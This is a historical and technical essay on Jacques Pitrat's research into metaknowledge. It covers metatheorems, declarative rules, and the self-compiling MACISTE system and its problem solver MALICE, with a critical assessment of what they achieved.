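# Jacques Pitrat's research on metaknowledge and reflective AI systems

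## Why Pitrat thought AI needs knowledge about knowledge

Jacques Pitrat (1934–2019) was the first person in France to research artificial intelligence. He trained as an engineer at the École polytechnique, joined the state's central armaments laboratory in 1959 and moved in 1967 to the CNRS, the national research organisation. He stayed there until he retired in 2000, and kept working until the last months of his life. In *L’œuvre scientifique de Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*, Prade and Haton (2022) trace the same few ideas through his work on theorem proving, chess, natural language and general problem solving. The main one is that an intelligent system must be able to examine and improve its own knowledge and methods. Pitrat called what it needs to do this metaknowledge, or knowledge about knowledge, such as how to use, judge, store or discover it.

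Pitrat's 1966 thesis already contained this idea. It describes a program that finds and proves theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Such a system has a few axioms and, typically, one rule of deduction, modus ponens, which concludes q from p and "p implies q". Pitrat wanted the program to find more rules itself. His former student Dominique Pastre gives an example in her slides for a memorial day, *Démonstration Automatique Métathéorèmes Connaissances déclaratives* (2020). If "p implies (q implies r)" is a theorem, four uses of modus ponens, with the axioms, lead to "q implies (p implies r)". These four steps work whatever p, q and r stand for, so the program can keep them as a new rule that swaps the two conditions in a single step. Pitrat called such a rule a metatheorem.

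Such metatheorems hold only for a particular set of axioms, so the thesis adds a level of metametatheorems, which produce metatheorems, and another level above that. One item on the top level turns any rule that needs two theorems into a recipe that takes one of them and makes a rule needing only the other. Applied to modus ponens, it gives the recipe "whenever 'p implies q' is a theorem, add the rule 'from p, conclude q'". Before keeping a new result, the program estimated how interesting it was, partly from its structure and number of connectives. It got as far as double negation and contraposition.

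### Facts, rules and inference engines

Pitrat modeled knowledge in general on formal logic. Porcheron (2022), in *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l’IA*, explains the approach with two statements, that Russell is a logician and that all logicians are odd. The first is a fact, and the second is a rule, which states that a conclusion follows if a premise holds. The rule is written ∀x Logician(x) ⊃ Odd(x) in logical notation and IF Logician(x) THEN Odd(x) in a program.

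An inference engine is the program that applies rules to facts. Here it substitutes Russell for x, finds that the premise now matches a stored fact, and adds the new fact that Russell is odd. The engine itself contains nothing about logicians, so it can do diagnosis if it is given medical facts and rules instead. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s worked this way, including MYCIN in medicine and DENDRAL, which identified organic molecules. The engine was the easy part, and most of the labour went into getting specialists to say what they knew so that somebody could write it down as rules.

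### The reply to Dreyfus

Pitrat doubted that this would work before most of the field had tried it. A French edition of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI, published in 1979, included a reply by Pitrat. According to Porcheron, Pitrat distinguished two arguments in the book. The first was that there were limits to what computers could do, and Pitrat answered that nobody could show that the same limits did not apply to the human mind. The second was that the methods then proposed for overcoming AI's difficulties would fail, and Pitrat agreed completely.

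Pitrat's reasons start with the difficulty of getting knowledge from experts. Much of what people know is unconscious, he wrote, and they store it in a form that a problem activates, so they cannot list it without one. There is some support for this in psychology. The 1996 paper *Competence in Human Beings and Knowledge-Based Systems* describes an experiment in which Schoenfeld asked people to divide a triangle into two equal areas with a line parallel to its base. Some had all the knowledge they needed but failed because they pursued bad ideas. A second group had no special expertise in geometry but weighed each idea before pursuing it. The real experts went straight to the answer. Their knowledge had become so closely tied to its use that they would have had trouble recovering its explicit form for an interviewer.

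Programs will therefore have to discover knowledge for themselves, Pitrat concluded. To do that they need knowledge about how to find knowledge.

The other half of the argument starts from the great deal of knowledge a capable system needs. A programmer could in principle write all of it into the program as procedural knowledge, which is a set of steps to carry out in a fixed order, but Pitrat thought that the program would be gigantic and that nobody would manage to debug or change it. He thought people should instead supply the knowledge *en vrac*, loose and in bulk, so that they can add, remove or alter one piece without disturbing the others. Knowledge in this form is declarative, meaning that it comes without instructions on when or in what order to use it. For example, "All logicians are odd" is declarative, while "When a new name comes in, look it up in the list of logicians, and if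 it is there, mark it as odd" is procedural.

Declarative knowledge is stored separately from the program that uses it, and it doesn't specify how it should be used. An engine with ten rules can try them all, but one with thousands has to choose. If the programmer builds the method of choosing into the engine, that part of the knowledge is again fixed inside a program. Pitrat's solution was to give the engine its own declarative knowledge about how to use knowledge efficiently, which is called metaknowledge. By 1982 he was describing the basic aim of AI as a general and efficient interpreter of declarative knowledge, in a remark that Prade and Haton quote.

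Pastre notes a drawback of declarative knowledge, which is that a computer usually works better with a procedural form, or even needs one, to run. She adds that the system should ideally do the translation itself.

The part of Pitrat's argument about quantity is sound engineering and applies to any large body of rules, but the part about discovery has a gap. A program that learns must have some method of learning, but that method could be a fixed procedure rather than declarative knowledge. AlphaGo Zero became the best Go player in the world in 2017 by playing against itself, starting with only the rules of the game. Porcheron counts it as a field of application for Pitrat's ideas, though on different principles. The relevant difference is that the program had no written heuristics about discovery that it could read and revise.

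### The 1990 book and its kinds of metaknowledge

Pitrat made the full case in *Métaconnaissance: futur de l'intelligence artificielle* (1990), a book of about 400 pages. He argued that a system of superior intelligence must know the field it works in and must also be able to study knowledge itself, by examining what it has to do, what it can do, what it knows and what it is currently doing.

Baron and Grandbastien (2022) outline Pitrat's book in *Introduction (FR)*, the opening piece of a memorial journal issue. Its epigraph is a question: how could anyone conceive of a superior intelligence that did not think about the statement of its problems, or that had nothing like human consciousness to let it know what it had done and why? Early on, the book covers the trouble expert systems have with large rule bases. One chapter deals with reflexivity, the ability of a system to observe its own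 working in order to control and improve it, and the second part deals with operating at several levels. Besides a glossary, Pitrat added what he called a "metabook" around the chapters, about the book's own making, vocabulary and mistakes. He also complained that conference referees expect a paper to satisfy them on every count, and that this discourages originality.

For the kinds of metaknowledge there is a summary by Paquette (1998), in *Représentation des métaconnaissances*. Some metaknowledge is passive. It consists of properties of a piece of knowledge (that it is true, say, or useful) and of knowledge about what particular people know. Active metaknowledge does something to other knowledge, and programmers can put it into a program as it stands. It comes in six sorts:

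| Active metaknowledge | What it does |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | Checks incoming knowledge for gaps and for conflicts with what the system already holds; completes or rewords it |
| Storage | Decides where and how to record knowledge, so that finding it does not mean scanning the whole memory |
| Search | Retrieves or reconstructs from memory what a problem calls for |
| Discovery | Makes new knowledge out of old, for instance by generalisation or analogy |
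| Use | Applies knowledge to a problem, manages plans and explains results |
| Expression | Chooses what to tell somebody, and how, given a model of that person |

Recognising a problem's type is another use of metaknowledge. Guin (2022), drawing on Pitrat's book in *Métaconnaissances et recherches en EIAH*, writes that classifying a problem comes before solving it and helps in choosing a good representation and a suitable technique. It can also give an idea of how hard the problem will be. A student integrating a function does this when she asks what sort of function it is before she calculates.

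### Ranking rules and finding prime numbers

The argument of 1979 leans on two of the six sorts, use and discovery. Use is easier to illustrate. A meta-rule is a rule whose subject is other rules, and Porcheron offers a pair of them:

- If R1 and R2 are rules, and R1 has fewer premises than R2, then R1 is easier to evaluate than R2.
- If R1 and R2 are rules, and R1 has fewer conclusions than R2, then R1 is less interesting to evaluate than R2.

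Suppose rule A has two premises and one conclusion, rule B has five premises and three conclusions, and someone enters those four numbers in the fact base as facts about rules. The engine that inferred that Russell is odd can now infer that A is easier to evaluate than B, and also less interesting. It needs no new machinery, which is the attraction of writing metaknowledge in the same form as other knowledge.

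The system still cannot choose which rule to run, because the two results conflict. Choosing requires a third meta-rule, perhaps one that favors easy rules when time is short. The meta-rules also apply to themselves, since they are rules too. Each has three premises (R1 is a rule, R2 is a rule, and the comparison) and one conclusion, so neither ranks above the other by their own criteria.

CREDEX, a working system of the period, did the same sort of thing on a larger scale. Pinson built it for her thesis under Pitrat to help bank analysts judge the risk of lending to a company, and describes it in *Métaconnaissance et modèles cognitifs de jugement* (2022). Ordinary rules assessed the company's commercial, financial, managerial and production sides. Meta-rules set the order of assessment, putting production first for an industrial firm and the commercial side first for a distributor.

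To illustrate discovery, Pitrat used to give his students a heuristic, a rule of thumb that often helps but guarantees nothing, from the American researcher Douglas Lenat. If a concept involves a set, the heuristic is to study the extreme cases, where the set has very few elements or very many. The divisors of a whole number form such a set. For example, 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12). At the lower extreme, 1 has a single divisor, and the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) have exactly two. Whoever follows the heuristic thus arrives at one of the central concepts of arithmetic without having been told that it exists. Porcheron sees nothing of obvious interest at the other extreme, though number theorists do study integers with unusually many divisors.

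The example came from two of Lenat's programs. AM (1976) used heuristics like this one, all supplied by Lenat, to search for mathematical concepts. EURISKO, which Lenat described in 1983, could also learn new heuristics, which makes it closer to what Pitrat had in mind. Lenat then moved on to CYC, a huge store of common-sense knowledge meant to make it easier for a system to acquire more. This change suggests that a few good heuristics may not achieve much when they have little other knowledge to work on.

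### Where the metaknowledge comes from

If experts cannot list what they know, they may be no better at listing how they choose among the things they know. Pitrat may only have replaced the problem of extracting experts' knowledge with that of extracting their knowledge of how to use it.

CREDEX supports this to some extent. The analysts' strategy varied with the problem and the analyst, and Pinson had to collect it from them and write it down explicitly, like any other expertise. Guin, who builds teaching software, also relies on people to state what they know, and designs models that guide teachers in doing so. *Competence in Human Beings and Knowledge-Based Systems* reports no definite answer to the question of how human beings acquire the knowledge that controls their reasoning.

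Still, the worry applies to some kinds of metaknowledge more than others. Nobody had to interview a specialist to write the meta-rules about premises and conclusions, which concern the form of rules and apply in banking as well as in medicine. Schoenfeld's second group is further evidence, because its members controlled their reasoning well, and explicitly, without being experts in the subject. If metaknowledge about how to use knowledge is general, people can write it once and use it in many fields, so moving the problem up a level makes it smaller.

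Discovery is much harder, as Porcheron acknowledges. The advice to "study the extreme cases" is good, but it does not help anyone see that the numbers with two divisors deserve a name and a theory.

Pitrat proposed starting with a small stock of metaknowledge that people would supply by hand. The system would use it to find more, including more knowledge about how to find knowledge. He compared this to the history of the hammer, in which people used crude hammers to make better ones. This was also his reply to the old complaint that a computer only does what we tell it to do, which he thought ill-founded. Everyone agrees that a computer does what we tell it, he wrote, and AI researchers want to tell it to behave intelligently. He thought that we do not yet know well how to tell it that, and so we should tell it to become more and more intelligent. This is bootstrapping, in which each version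 of a system helps to build the next. *Implementation of a reflective system* (1996) describes MACISTE, a program to which Pitrat gave its metaknowledge in more and more declarative form.

Pitrat expected progress to be slow at first and then to pick up, since every advance would speed up the ones after it. His argument doesn't guarantee this, because the easy discoveries might come first and each new one might take more work than the last. The process also can't start with too little metaknowledge. Porcheron reports that Pitrat always insisted that it is extremely difficult to find the minimal set of learning metaknowledge needed to start it. In his thesis, eight general metametatheorems and five more on the level above were enough, but that was for propositional logic.

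## How MACISTE used its own rules to compile its rules

MACISTE was Pitrat's attempt at such a bootstrap with an inference engine. He began it in the first half of the 1980s and worked on it alone. According to Starynkevitch and Chakravarti (2021), in *Le projet RefPerSys, un successeur potentiel du système Caia de Jacques Pitrat*, it seems to have started as a few thousand lines of hand-written C, a programming language in which the programmer spells out every step. Over the following years, Pitrat replaced this code with declarative rules, which MACISTE itself translated into C.

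The translation involves choices, because one declarative statement can correspond to several procedures. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti quote Pitrat's 1982 example, A = ADD(B, C), which means that A is the sum of B and C. A program that has B and C can add them to get A. If it has A and one of the others, it can subtract to get the third. If it has all three and they do not add up, there is a contradiction. In C each of these uses needs its own instructions, so somebody has to decide in advance which one is wanted, and MACISTE makes such decisions with metaknowledge.

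### From rules to C

Pitrat gave a copy of MACISTE to the programmer Basile Starynkevitch, whose examination of it is part of a workshop report by Pitrat, Starynkevitch and colleagues (2001), *Colloque Métaconnaissance de Berder, 19-21 septembre 2001*. One of the examples is a set of four rules for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers A and B, meaning the largest number that divides both. The method is Euclid's:

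- If B is more than 1 and A is at least as large as B, let X be A and Y be B.
- If A is more than 1 and smaller than B, let X be B and Y be A.
- Let H be the remainder of X divided by Y.
- If H is 0, the answer is Y. If H is more than 1, start again with Y in place of X and H in place of Y. Otherwise the answer is 1.

For 12 and 18, X is 18 and Y is 12, and the remainder is 6. The next round divides 12 by 6, which leaves no remainder, so the answer is 6.

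Pitrat called a set of rules like this an expertise. Its rules have no fixed order, so the compiler has to work out that X and Y must come before the remainder. MACISTE compiled these four rules into two C functions. The first has 30 lines, accepts any two numbers and puts the larger first before dividing. The second has 20 lines and handles the later rounds. The numbers are already in order by then, so it omits the first two rules, and it uses a simple loop instead of restarting the whole procedure. MACISTE could make these optimizations, as a good programmer would, because it had a record of every place where its knowledge used the expertise and compiled a separate version for each way of using it.

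The compiler is itself a collection of expertises. One of them sometimes splits a rule set into segments. Others turn the rules into graphs, work out what type of value each variable holds, merge the graphs and write the C code. Since these expertises are written in the same language as the divisor rules, MACISTE can compile them the same way. The current compiled version of the compiler translates the compiler's own rules into C code, which is the next version.

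To compile its own rules, MACISTE needed rules that could take other rules apart and build new ones. *Speaking about and Acting upon Oneself* (1996), a report from Pitrat's laboratory, describes two functions for this, MATCH and CREATE. Both take a description of a piece of knowledge in mathematical notation, so someone writing a rule about rules doesn't have to worry about how the computer stores them. The expertises that compile MATCH and CREATE also use both functions.

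In *Implementation of a reflective system*, Pitrat distinguished two kinds of reflection in MACISTE. The first is the application of metaknowledge to itself, and compilation is the main example. The second is the system's ability to observe its own behaviour.

### Where the first compiler came from

If the compiler consists of rules that need compiling, it is hard to see how it could ever start. Programmers already faced this puzzle when they wanted to write the compiler for a language in that same language, and they solved it by working in stages. Porcheron, who wrote his thesis on the subject under Pitrat, sets them out:

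1. Write a compiler for a small part of the language directly in machine code. This part might include only one kind of loop, for example.
2. Using only that small part, write a compiler for a larger part of the language.
3. Run the first compiler on the second. The result is a program that the machine can execute and that compiles the larger part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is a compiler for the whole language, written in the language.

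At every stage the compiler doing the work already exists, so the paradox disappears.

Pitrat showed that the same method works for rules. A starting engine takes the place of the first compiler. It accepts only some types of premise and runs the rules in the order their author wrote them. That order is procedural knowledge, and the author has to get it right. The starting engine runs meta-rules that compile a richer language. The author can then rewrite the meta-rules in that language without ordering them, and the final engine chooses the order.

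In a 1986 lecture in Montpellier, recalled by Quinqueton (2022) in *Métaconnaissance ou Apprentissage en profondeur ?*, Pitrat described the work as replacing instructions in the inference engine with rules. He proposed measuring its speed by a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope, equal to the time it takes to halve the number of instructions left in the program. An engine of 8,000 instructions with a half-life of one year would have 1,000 left after three years.

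By 2001 MACISTE had generated all its own C code, apart from some small scripts and routines that were useful only for debugging, so almost nothing remained in the engine to halve. However, the half-life measures only what remains in the engine, and the rules that replace it may still be procedural. MACISTE's rule language has words for "first" and "last", which fix the order of actions, and the expertise that handles the user's commands uses them repeatedly. Starynkevitch found this expertise not very declarative, though he thought that natural in a program that has to follow what its user types.

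Bootstrapping is also risky, because a wrong rule in the compiler may leave the next version too damaged to translate the correction. *What does 'Itself' Mean?* (1996) calls the difficulties that arise during a bootstrap "metabugs" and "deadlocks", and recommends keeping several versions of a piece of knowledge to limit the harm. It also describes seven forms that a piece of knowledge can take in MACISTE. Starynkevitch mentions a passive form for editing, an active form for an interpreter and executable forms. Because these forms are separate, a bad edit to the passive form does no damage until MACISTE translates it.

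### A rule that can trigger itself

To put loose rules into a good order, a compiler needs to know which of them can set off which others. Porcheron gives an example with an ordinary rule, R1, and a meta-rule, MR1. In words, they are:

- **R1:** If y is a friend of x, z is a friend of y, and z is over 20, then add z to the friends of x.
- **MR1:** If c is a conclusion of rule r1, p is a premise of rule r2, c and p concern the same relation, and c adds something, then r1 influences r2.

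MR1 does not require r1 and r2 to be different rules, so the engine can substitute R1 for both. R1's conclusion adds to somebody's friends and its first premise concerns somebody's friends, so R1 influences itself.

Suppose Ann's only friend is Bob, Bob's only friend is Carl, Carl's only friend is Dora, and all four are over 20. R1 adds the fact that Carl is a friend of Ann. This fact matches R1's first premise, so R1 can then add that Dora is a friend of Ann. The process soon stops in this case. But if Ann and Bob are friends of each other, R1 adds that Ann is a friend of herself, and an engine that did not check for facts it already had could keep adding that fact forever. MR1 therefore detects a risk of looping, but not whether a loop will occur.

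MR1 also applies to itself. Its conclusion is about influence between rules and none of its premises is, so it does not influence itself.

Porcheron's compiler collects these influences in what he calls a propagation graph. It splits the graph into connected parts, orders them and decides how much useful information to keep in memory while the rules run. If some of the rules amount to a fixed procedure, it generates ordinary code for them.

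### Porcheron's experiment

For his 1990 thesis, Porcheron tested the idea in his own system, MILORE. It had 500 meta-rules, of which 100 generated the starting language and 400 analysed and compiled the final one.

He first tried it on a prototype expert system from the Compagnie Générale d'Électricité, the industrial company where he was working on his thesis. Porcheron's slides for the 2020 memorial day describe a test with about fifteen rules for diagnosing faults in a computer system, in which he varied the number of machines. After compilation, the expert system drew all possible conclusions from its initial facts much faster than it did with a conventional inference engine.

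When Porcheron showed him these results, Pitrat said that they were very good, but that the compiler should now be applied to itself. Porcheron chose about 40 of its meta-rules, the ones that compile the conditions of rules, and compared three ways of running them:

| Engine | Form of the 40 meta-rules | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional inference engine | Run without MILORE's compilation | Slowest |
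| Starting engine | In the starting language, with rules and conditions in an order set by hand | Slightly slower than the final engine |
| Final engine | In the final language, with no set order, after compilation by the meta-rules themselves | Fastest |

The 2022 account gives no timings.

The final engine was only slightly faster than the starting engine, but this is the more interesting result because the starting engine used Porcheron's ordering and the final engine did not. This supports Pitrat's view that people can supply knowledge in no particular order and let the machine order it.

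Porcheron concludes that the system had improved itself, which is true in the limited sense that the compiler made its own rules run faster. But Porcheron had written those rules, and the compiler did not discover a better way of compiling. This kind of gain also does not build on itself, because running the faster compiler on the same rules again would normally just produce the same code sooner. The test used only 15 diagnostic rules and 40 meta-rules, far fewer than in the large bodies of knowledge for which Pitrat thought metaknowledge essential.

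### MACISTE through another user's eyes

MACISTE was a much larger system. Starynkevitch counted more than 750 expertises, and his copy came with 1,328 C files containing 160,472 lines. A single command regenerates the whole program from its rules. On his PC this took about six minutes, including the ordinary C compiler's time, and produced 1,154 files with 138,904 lines. Some files in the original copy seem to have been temporary.

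Someone other than Pitrat, using a different computer, got MACISTE to recompile all its rules, including those of the compiler. This is good evidence for Pitrat's central claim about the system.

Starynkevitch thought it remarkable that one man had written a system comparable in size to those written by whole teams. Clips, a widely used inference engine, had about 140,000 lines. Comparing line counts favors MACISTE, because generated code tends to be long. For example, the compiler for the programming language Mercury, also on his list, had about 300,000 lines of Mercury that became more than 1.5 million lines of C.

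MACISTE stores its knowledge as named objects, each with a list of attributes and their values. It had more than 2,000 of these objects, including expertises, functions and attributes. This is convenient for metaknowledge, since a rule can refer to an expertise in the same way as to any other object. In the computer's memory the lists are chains of number triplets, and on disk one file of about 27 megabytes holds all the system's knowledge. Starynkevitch would have preferred a more flexible use of memory, but this was not one of his main difficulties.

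The user worked with MACISTE through short typed commands, many of them a single letter. A typing mistake usually produced only a beep, and there was no help function. Starynkevitch once got the system to print 10,520 lines listing what looked like several hundred expertises, but later could not work out which keys he had pressed.

Reading the rules was no easier. He reproduced one small expertise, ALCTV, in full with its C code, and invited readers to guess what it did, since he had no idea. He suggested giving every object a description of its purpose, but only Pitrat could have written these descriptions. After about twenty hours of study, he still did not understand the compiler, the problem solver MALICE or how Pitrat extended the rule language. He was not sure that a year of full-time work would be enough.

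### Checking and reusing a one-man system

An undated wiki page, *Jacques Pitrat*, praises Pitrat's book but regrets that MACISTE is undocumented and that hardly anyone else can use it. This is a serious objection, because other people need to check a research program's results and build on them. It matters even more here because, as Prade and Haton observe, Pitrat put his ideas directly into programs and did not develop formal theories of reasoning or learning. He was not much interested in proofs about the programs either. Quinqueton remembers that when a software engineering researcher asked him in 1986 how he dealt with proving that a program was correct and would terminate, Pitrat replied that the asylums were full of people with bugs.

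The objection is weakest against the method of compilation. Starynkevitch regenerated MACISTE, and Porcheron built a separate system on the same principles, so the method did not depend on Pitrat's own code. An outsider would find it much harder to judge how good MACISTE's metaknowledge was, or how much of it was really declarative.

According to Starynkevitch and Chakravarti, Pitrat did not want to lose time on documentation or on making his programs portable, and was too modest to share his code with students and colleagues. In *Artificial Beings* (2009) he argued that an accurate description of a large AI system would take thousands of pages, and that only its author could give one. He had the same problem with Lenat's EURISKO, which he admired but felt unable to describe properly because he could not examine its programs or experiment with it. His account of the difficulty is fair, but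 the same difficulty meant that readers of his own papers had to take a great deal on trust.

Bootstrapping makes documentation harder still, because each version comes from the one before. Starynkevitch suspected that nobody could fully understand MACISTE without its earlier versions. By 2009, Pitrat was calling the system CAIA and estimated that there had been about 1,500 versions since 1985.

Pitrat gave Starynkevitch the code of CAIA in 2016 and allowed him to release it. The published code is hard to understand. A program wrote the C files, so they have short, obscure names and no explanatory comments. The rules are in binary files, and Pitrat had described their format only in handwritten notebooks.

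One of CAIA's rules produces program files with the ending that Apple computers use. Starynkevitch, an experienced programmer who did not already know the system, spent several hours trying to change it to the Linux ending and failed. Declarative knowledge was supposed to make small changes like this easy.

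## How MALICE observed its own problem solving and experimented on it

MACISTE could recompile its rules, but Pitrat still had to write them and find out by trial and error which ones worked well. He wanted the system to take over part of this work too. His paper *MALICE, notre collègue* ("MALICE, our colleague"), in the 2001 workshop report by Pitrat and colleagues, describes his progress on MALICE, the part of MACISTE that solves problems.

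Researchers usually design an AI system without its help and only then let it solve problems. Pitrat objected that this leaves unclear whether the intelligence belongs to the system or to its designer. He also thought designers were bad at part of the job, especially tuning the many settings that govern a program's behaviour, because they lack the time and patience to run and analyse all the experiments. Articles also have no room to list every setting, which makes it hard to reproduce another researcher's results. Pitrat thought people were good at inventing concepts and machines at running experiments, so the machine should help with the design. Allen Newell and his colleagues had proposed something similar for their General Problem Solver in 1960, but nobody implemented it.

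### What the designers of a Sokoban program did

Pitrat went through the development of Rolling Stone, a Sokoban program by Andreas Junghanns and Jonathan Schaeffer, to show how much of a designer's work a machine could do. In Sokoban, the player pushes stones through a maze onto goal squares. The player cannot pull the stones, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Solutions can also be long, and one of the 90 test problems takes 674 pushes.

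The two researchers first tried an existing general solver, Blackbox. It solved problems with one or two stones in seconds but none from the test set, where even the easiest have six. They then wrote their own program around a standard search algorithm that needs an estimate of how far each position is from a solution. Their article gives the number of test problems solved after each change, and Pitrat drew a general principle from each one:

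| Change to Rolling Stone | Problems solved | Pitrat's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the distance by sending each stone to its nearest goal square | 0 | Start with the simplest functions |
| Allow only one stone per goal square in the estimate | 0 | If results are poor, allow for conflicts between the parts of the goal |
| Remember positions already met | 5 | If actions can come in any order, avoid analysing the same situation twice |
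| First try pushing the same stone again | 4 | Keep some continuity between actions |
| Give up when a simple pattern shows that a stone is stuck | 5 | Supply patterns that rule out a solution |
| Treat a series of pushes, such as through a tunnel, as one move | 17 | Combine actions that are usually worth completing together |
| Prefer moves that lead to such a series | 24 | Favor situations where an effective method may apply |
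| Analyse failures in part of the maze and keep the pattern responsible | 48 | Find out why a situation fails, and generalise the reason |
| Prefer moves that depend on the previous ones | 50 | Favor actions that earlier actions made possible |
| Almost double the penalty for difficult patterns | 54 | Treat a sign of difficulty as worse than calculated |
| Restart with different settings after a while | 57 | Restart instead of using up all the time on a poor attempt |

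When the fourth change lowered the score from 5 to 4, the researchers kept it because they thought the idea was sound and the loss was bad luck. Tests on the final program showed that they were right. Pitrat drew from this a principle for managing the work, that a sound idea should be kept despite a small loss but checked again later. He called the principle about penalties doubtful and added that a doubtful principle needs careful testing.

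Pitrat pointed out that AI researchers already know most of these principles and have used them in completely different fields. For example, treating a series of pushes as one move resembles using the metatheorems of his 1966 thesis, which replaced several steps of deduction with one. He thought an automatic system should be able to choose from these same methods to build a good solver for each new problem.

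The list describes what the designers did well enough, but it would be hard to follow as instructions. Pitrat already knew which changes had worked. A machine would have had to choose among the principles itself, with little to guide it, because the first two changes left the score at zero. The largest gain, from 24 to 48, came from the step Pitrat considered most delicate, and "Find out why a situation fails" leaves most of that step to be programmed.

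### How MALICE solves a problem

MALICE is based on ALICE, a general solver that Jean-Louis Laurière described in a 1976 thesis. Pitrat supervised the thesis, and a CNRS tribute counts this among his contributions to the birth of constraint programming. ALICE handles constraint satisfaction problems, which require finding values for unknowns that meet a set of conditions. An example is the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a different digit. ALICE treats such a problem as finding links between two sets, here the ten letters and the ten digits. Each letter must have exactly one link, no digit may have more than one, and the sum must be correct.

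MALICE uses rules to remove possible links and add new constraints. A rule allows the program to take an action when certain conditions hold, but does not require it to. Under rule R6, for instance, there is a contradiction if the two sides of an equation cannot be equal. Suppose that A + B = C + D, where A and B are each at most 7, and C and D are each at least 10. The left side is at most 14 and the right side is at least 20, so the equation has no solution.

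The limits do not have to be exact. If a quick calculation puts the upper limit of the left side at 17 instead of 14, R6 still finds the contradiction. If it puts the limit at 25, R6 misses the contradiction, but it never reports a false one. Pitrat therefore suggested starting with quick estimates and calculating more precisely only when the two limits are close.

The knowledge of when to use R6 is in the action sequences, not in R6 itself. These sequences specify what MALICE should consider after each of seven kinds of event, such as the creation of a constraint or the removal of a possible link. They also give each attempt one of seven priority levels, from very low to very high. MALICE always makes the highest-priority attempt in the queue, and any resulting events can add more attempts.

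R6 has high priority for a new equation with two variables but very low priority for one with 15, because the rule then takes longer to check and is much less likely to apply. R6 becomes more promising when the largest possible value of a variable falls, since this may lower the upper limit of one side of the equation. A fall of 14 or more raises the priority by three levels, from very low to medium for an equation with 15 variables. Working out a priority for every equation that contains the variable takes time, and there may be a great many, so MALICE can postpone deciding whether to consider R6 at all and give that decision its own priority.

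If the rules are not enough, MALICE has to choose a variable and try its possible values in turn, returning to the last choice whenever it meets a contradiction. These choices form the search tree. MALICE selects the variable by combining many pieces of advice, each with its own importance. One piece favors variables that appear in many constraints, and a more important one favors variables in short equations. The method of combining the advice comes from CREDEX, Pinson's system for judging the risk of bank loans.

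MALICE can also stop reasoning and write a program that tries the remaining combinations. Laurière had done this in Rabbit, the successor to ALICE. As Quinqueton explains, Rabbit kept reasoning as long as this narrowed the possibilities enough, then generated, compiled and ran a program to search the rest. Pitrat said that such a system has to be "meta-intelligent", meaning intelligent enough to realise that being intelligent is sometimes of no use. The initial reasoning still helps, because it eliminates values and shows in what order to try the variables. However, a solution found by brute force is hard to explain.

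MALICE solved DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT and proved that 526485 + 197485 = 723970 was the only solution. It had to choose between two alternatives only twice. Pitrat did not know many people who could do that. He attributed such results to the computer's speed, which lets it try far more methods than a person would, including some that nobody would think of using on that problem.

### Extracting an explanation from the trace

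While MALICE works, it keeps a trace, which is a record of every attempt. Most of these attempts turn out to be useless, so MALICE goes back through the trace to find the ones that mattered:

1. It marks the steps that were clearly necessary, such as giving a variable its value or finding a contradiction.
2. It also marks every removal of a possible value. Some of these may have been unnecessary, but a removal can affect a later calculation in ways that are hard to see.
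3. It adds the steps that prepared the marked ones, then the steps that prepared those, and so on back to the start.

Pitrat called the result an explanation of the solution. It may include a few unnecessary steps but never leaves out an essential one, and it contains only a small fraction of what MALICE tried.

The explanation provides a way to judge the rules. If MALICE often uses a rule that rarely appears in explanations, it should use the rule less. The rule's conditions may seldom hold, or the rule may produce constraints that don't contribute to a solution. If a rule with very low priority turns out to be essential, its priority is probably wrong. MALICE stores these results with each rule, and they can show that a rule is very useful for some problems and useless for others.

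Pitrat uses "monitoring" to mean watching one's own problem solving while it runs in order to redirect it. A long period without a useful step is a sign of poor monitoring. Such periods often occur when MALICE creates many constraints that contribute nothing.

The search tree can contain other clues. If MALICE tries the values 1 to 5 for X and finds each time that Y must be 8, it may have been possible to prove that Y is 8 before trying any value of X. If setting X to 2 leads immediately to a contradiction, a rule might have eliminated 2 beforehand. MALICE can investigate both anomalies by solving the problem again and allowing many more rules just before it chooses a value for X. If the tree shrinks, it can learn which attempts it should have made.

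### Predictions, surprises and problem P34

MALICE begins some experiments with a prediction. If an explanation contains no steps of very low priority, MALICE solves the problem again without allowing such steps. It predicts that the search tree will be the same size, but that the solution will take fewer attempts and less time. Pitrat considered wrong predictions especially valuable, because a surprise means there is something to understand.

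One possible cause is that "useless" constraints still influence which variables MALICE chooses, since a variable that appears in many of them looks like a good one to try first. Without these constraints, MALICE may choose another variable, and the search may go worse. A small difference in time may only be due to imprecise measurement. If the cause were a bug in MALICE, Pitrat would have to deal with it.

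By 2001, MALICE could do several other experiments. It could switch off a rule that had rarely helped, to see whether other rules did the same work, or switch one off "simply out of curiosity", as Pitrat put it. It could also change a rule's priority, or compare ordinary solving with a brute-force program. An earlier system, Parchemal's SEPIAR (1988), had already shown that such experiments were possible and useful. To run them unattended, MALICE had to recover from its own errors, and it kept a journal to avoid repeating experiments.

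MALICE also solved the same problem repeatedly, each time raising the priority threshold below which it made no attempts. On problem P14, a higher threshold led to many more failed branches but took less time. Pitrat says in one passage that allowing low-priority attempts often takes more time, and in another that it generally takes less. This inconsistency supports his view that a system should discover such laws by experiment.

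On problem P34, MALICE allowed ten minutes for each threshold and estimated how much of the search tree it had covered. The estimate was 31% at the "fairly high" threshold and 1 to 2% at the others. At those rates, a complete search would take roughly half an hour at the fairly high threshold and 8 to 17 hours at the others, although Pitrat warned that the estimates were imprecise. MALICE ran the problem again at the fairly high threshold with four times as much time and found the solution.

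Pitrat thought this threshold worked better only because it happened to make MALICE choose the variables in a better order. He believed one should know how to profit from such luck, so he proposed keeping that order and trying other thresholds, since lower ones usually give smaller trees. This would also have been a good test of his explanation, but the paper gives no result.

### What MALICE could not yet do

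MALICE could find anomalies and do experiments, but Pitrat acknowledged that it could not yet fully use what it found. It had 70 rules, which he thought too few compared with the methods of a human expert. He had written the action sequences himself and used a single set for all problems. He wanted meta-rules that would create a suitable set for each type of problem and improve it after experiments. Much of the metaknowledge was also still in MACISTE's language, which was only partly declarative.

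MALICE also could not look for symmetries in a problem. If A and B appear only in one sum, swapping their values makes no difference, and the constraint A ≤ B removes the duplicate solutions. Without such constraints, MALICE would find 1,024 versions of the same solution in a problem with ten independent pairs of this kind.

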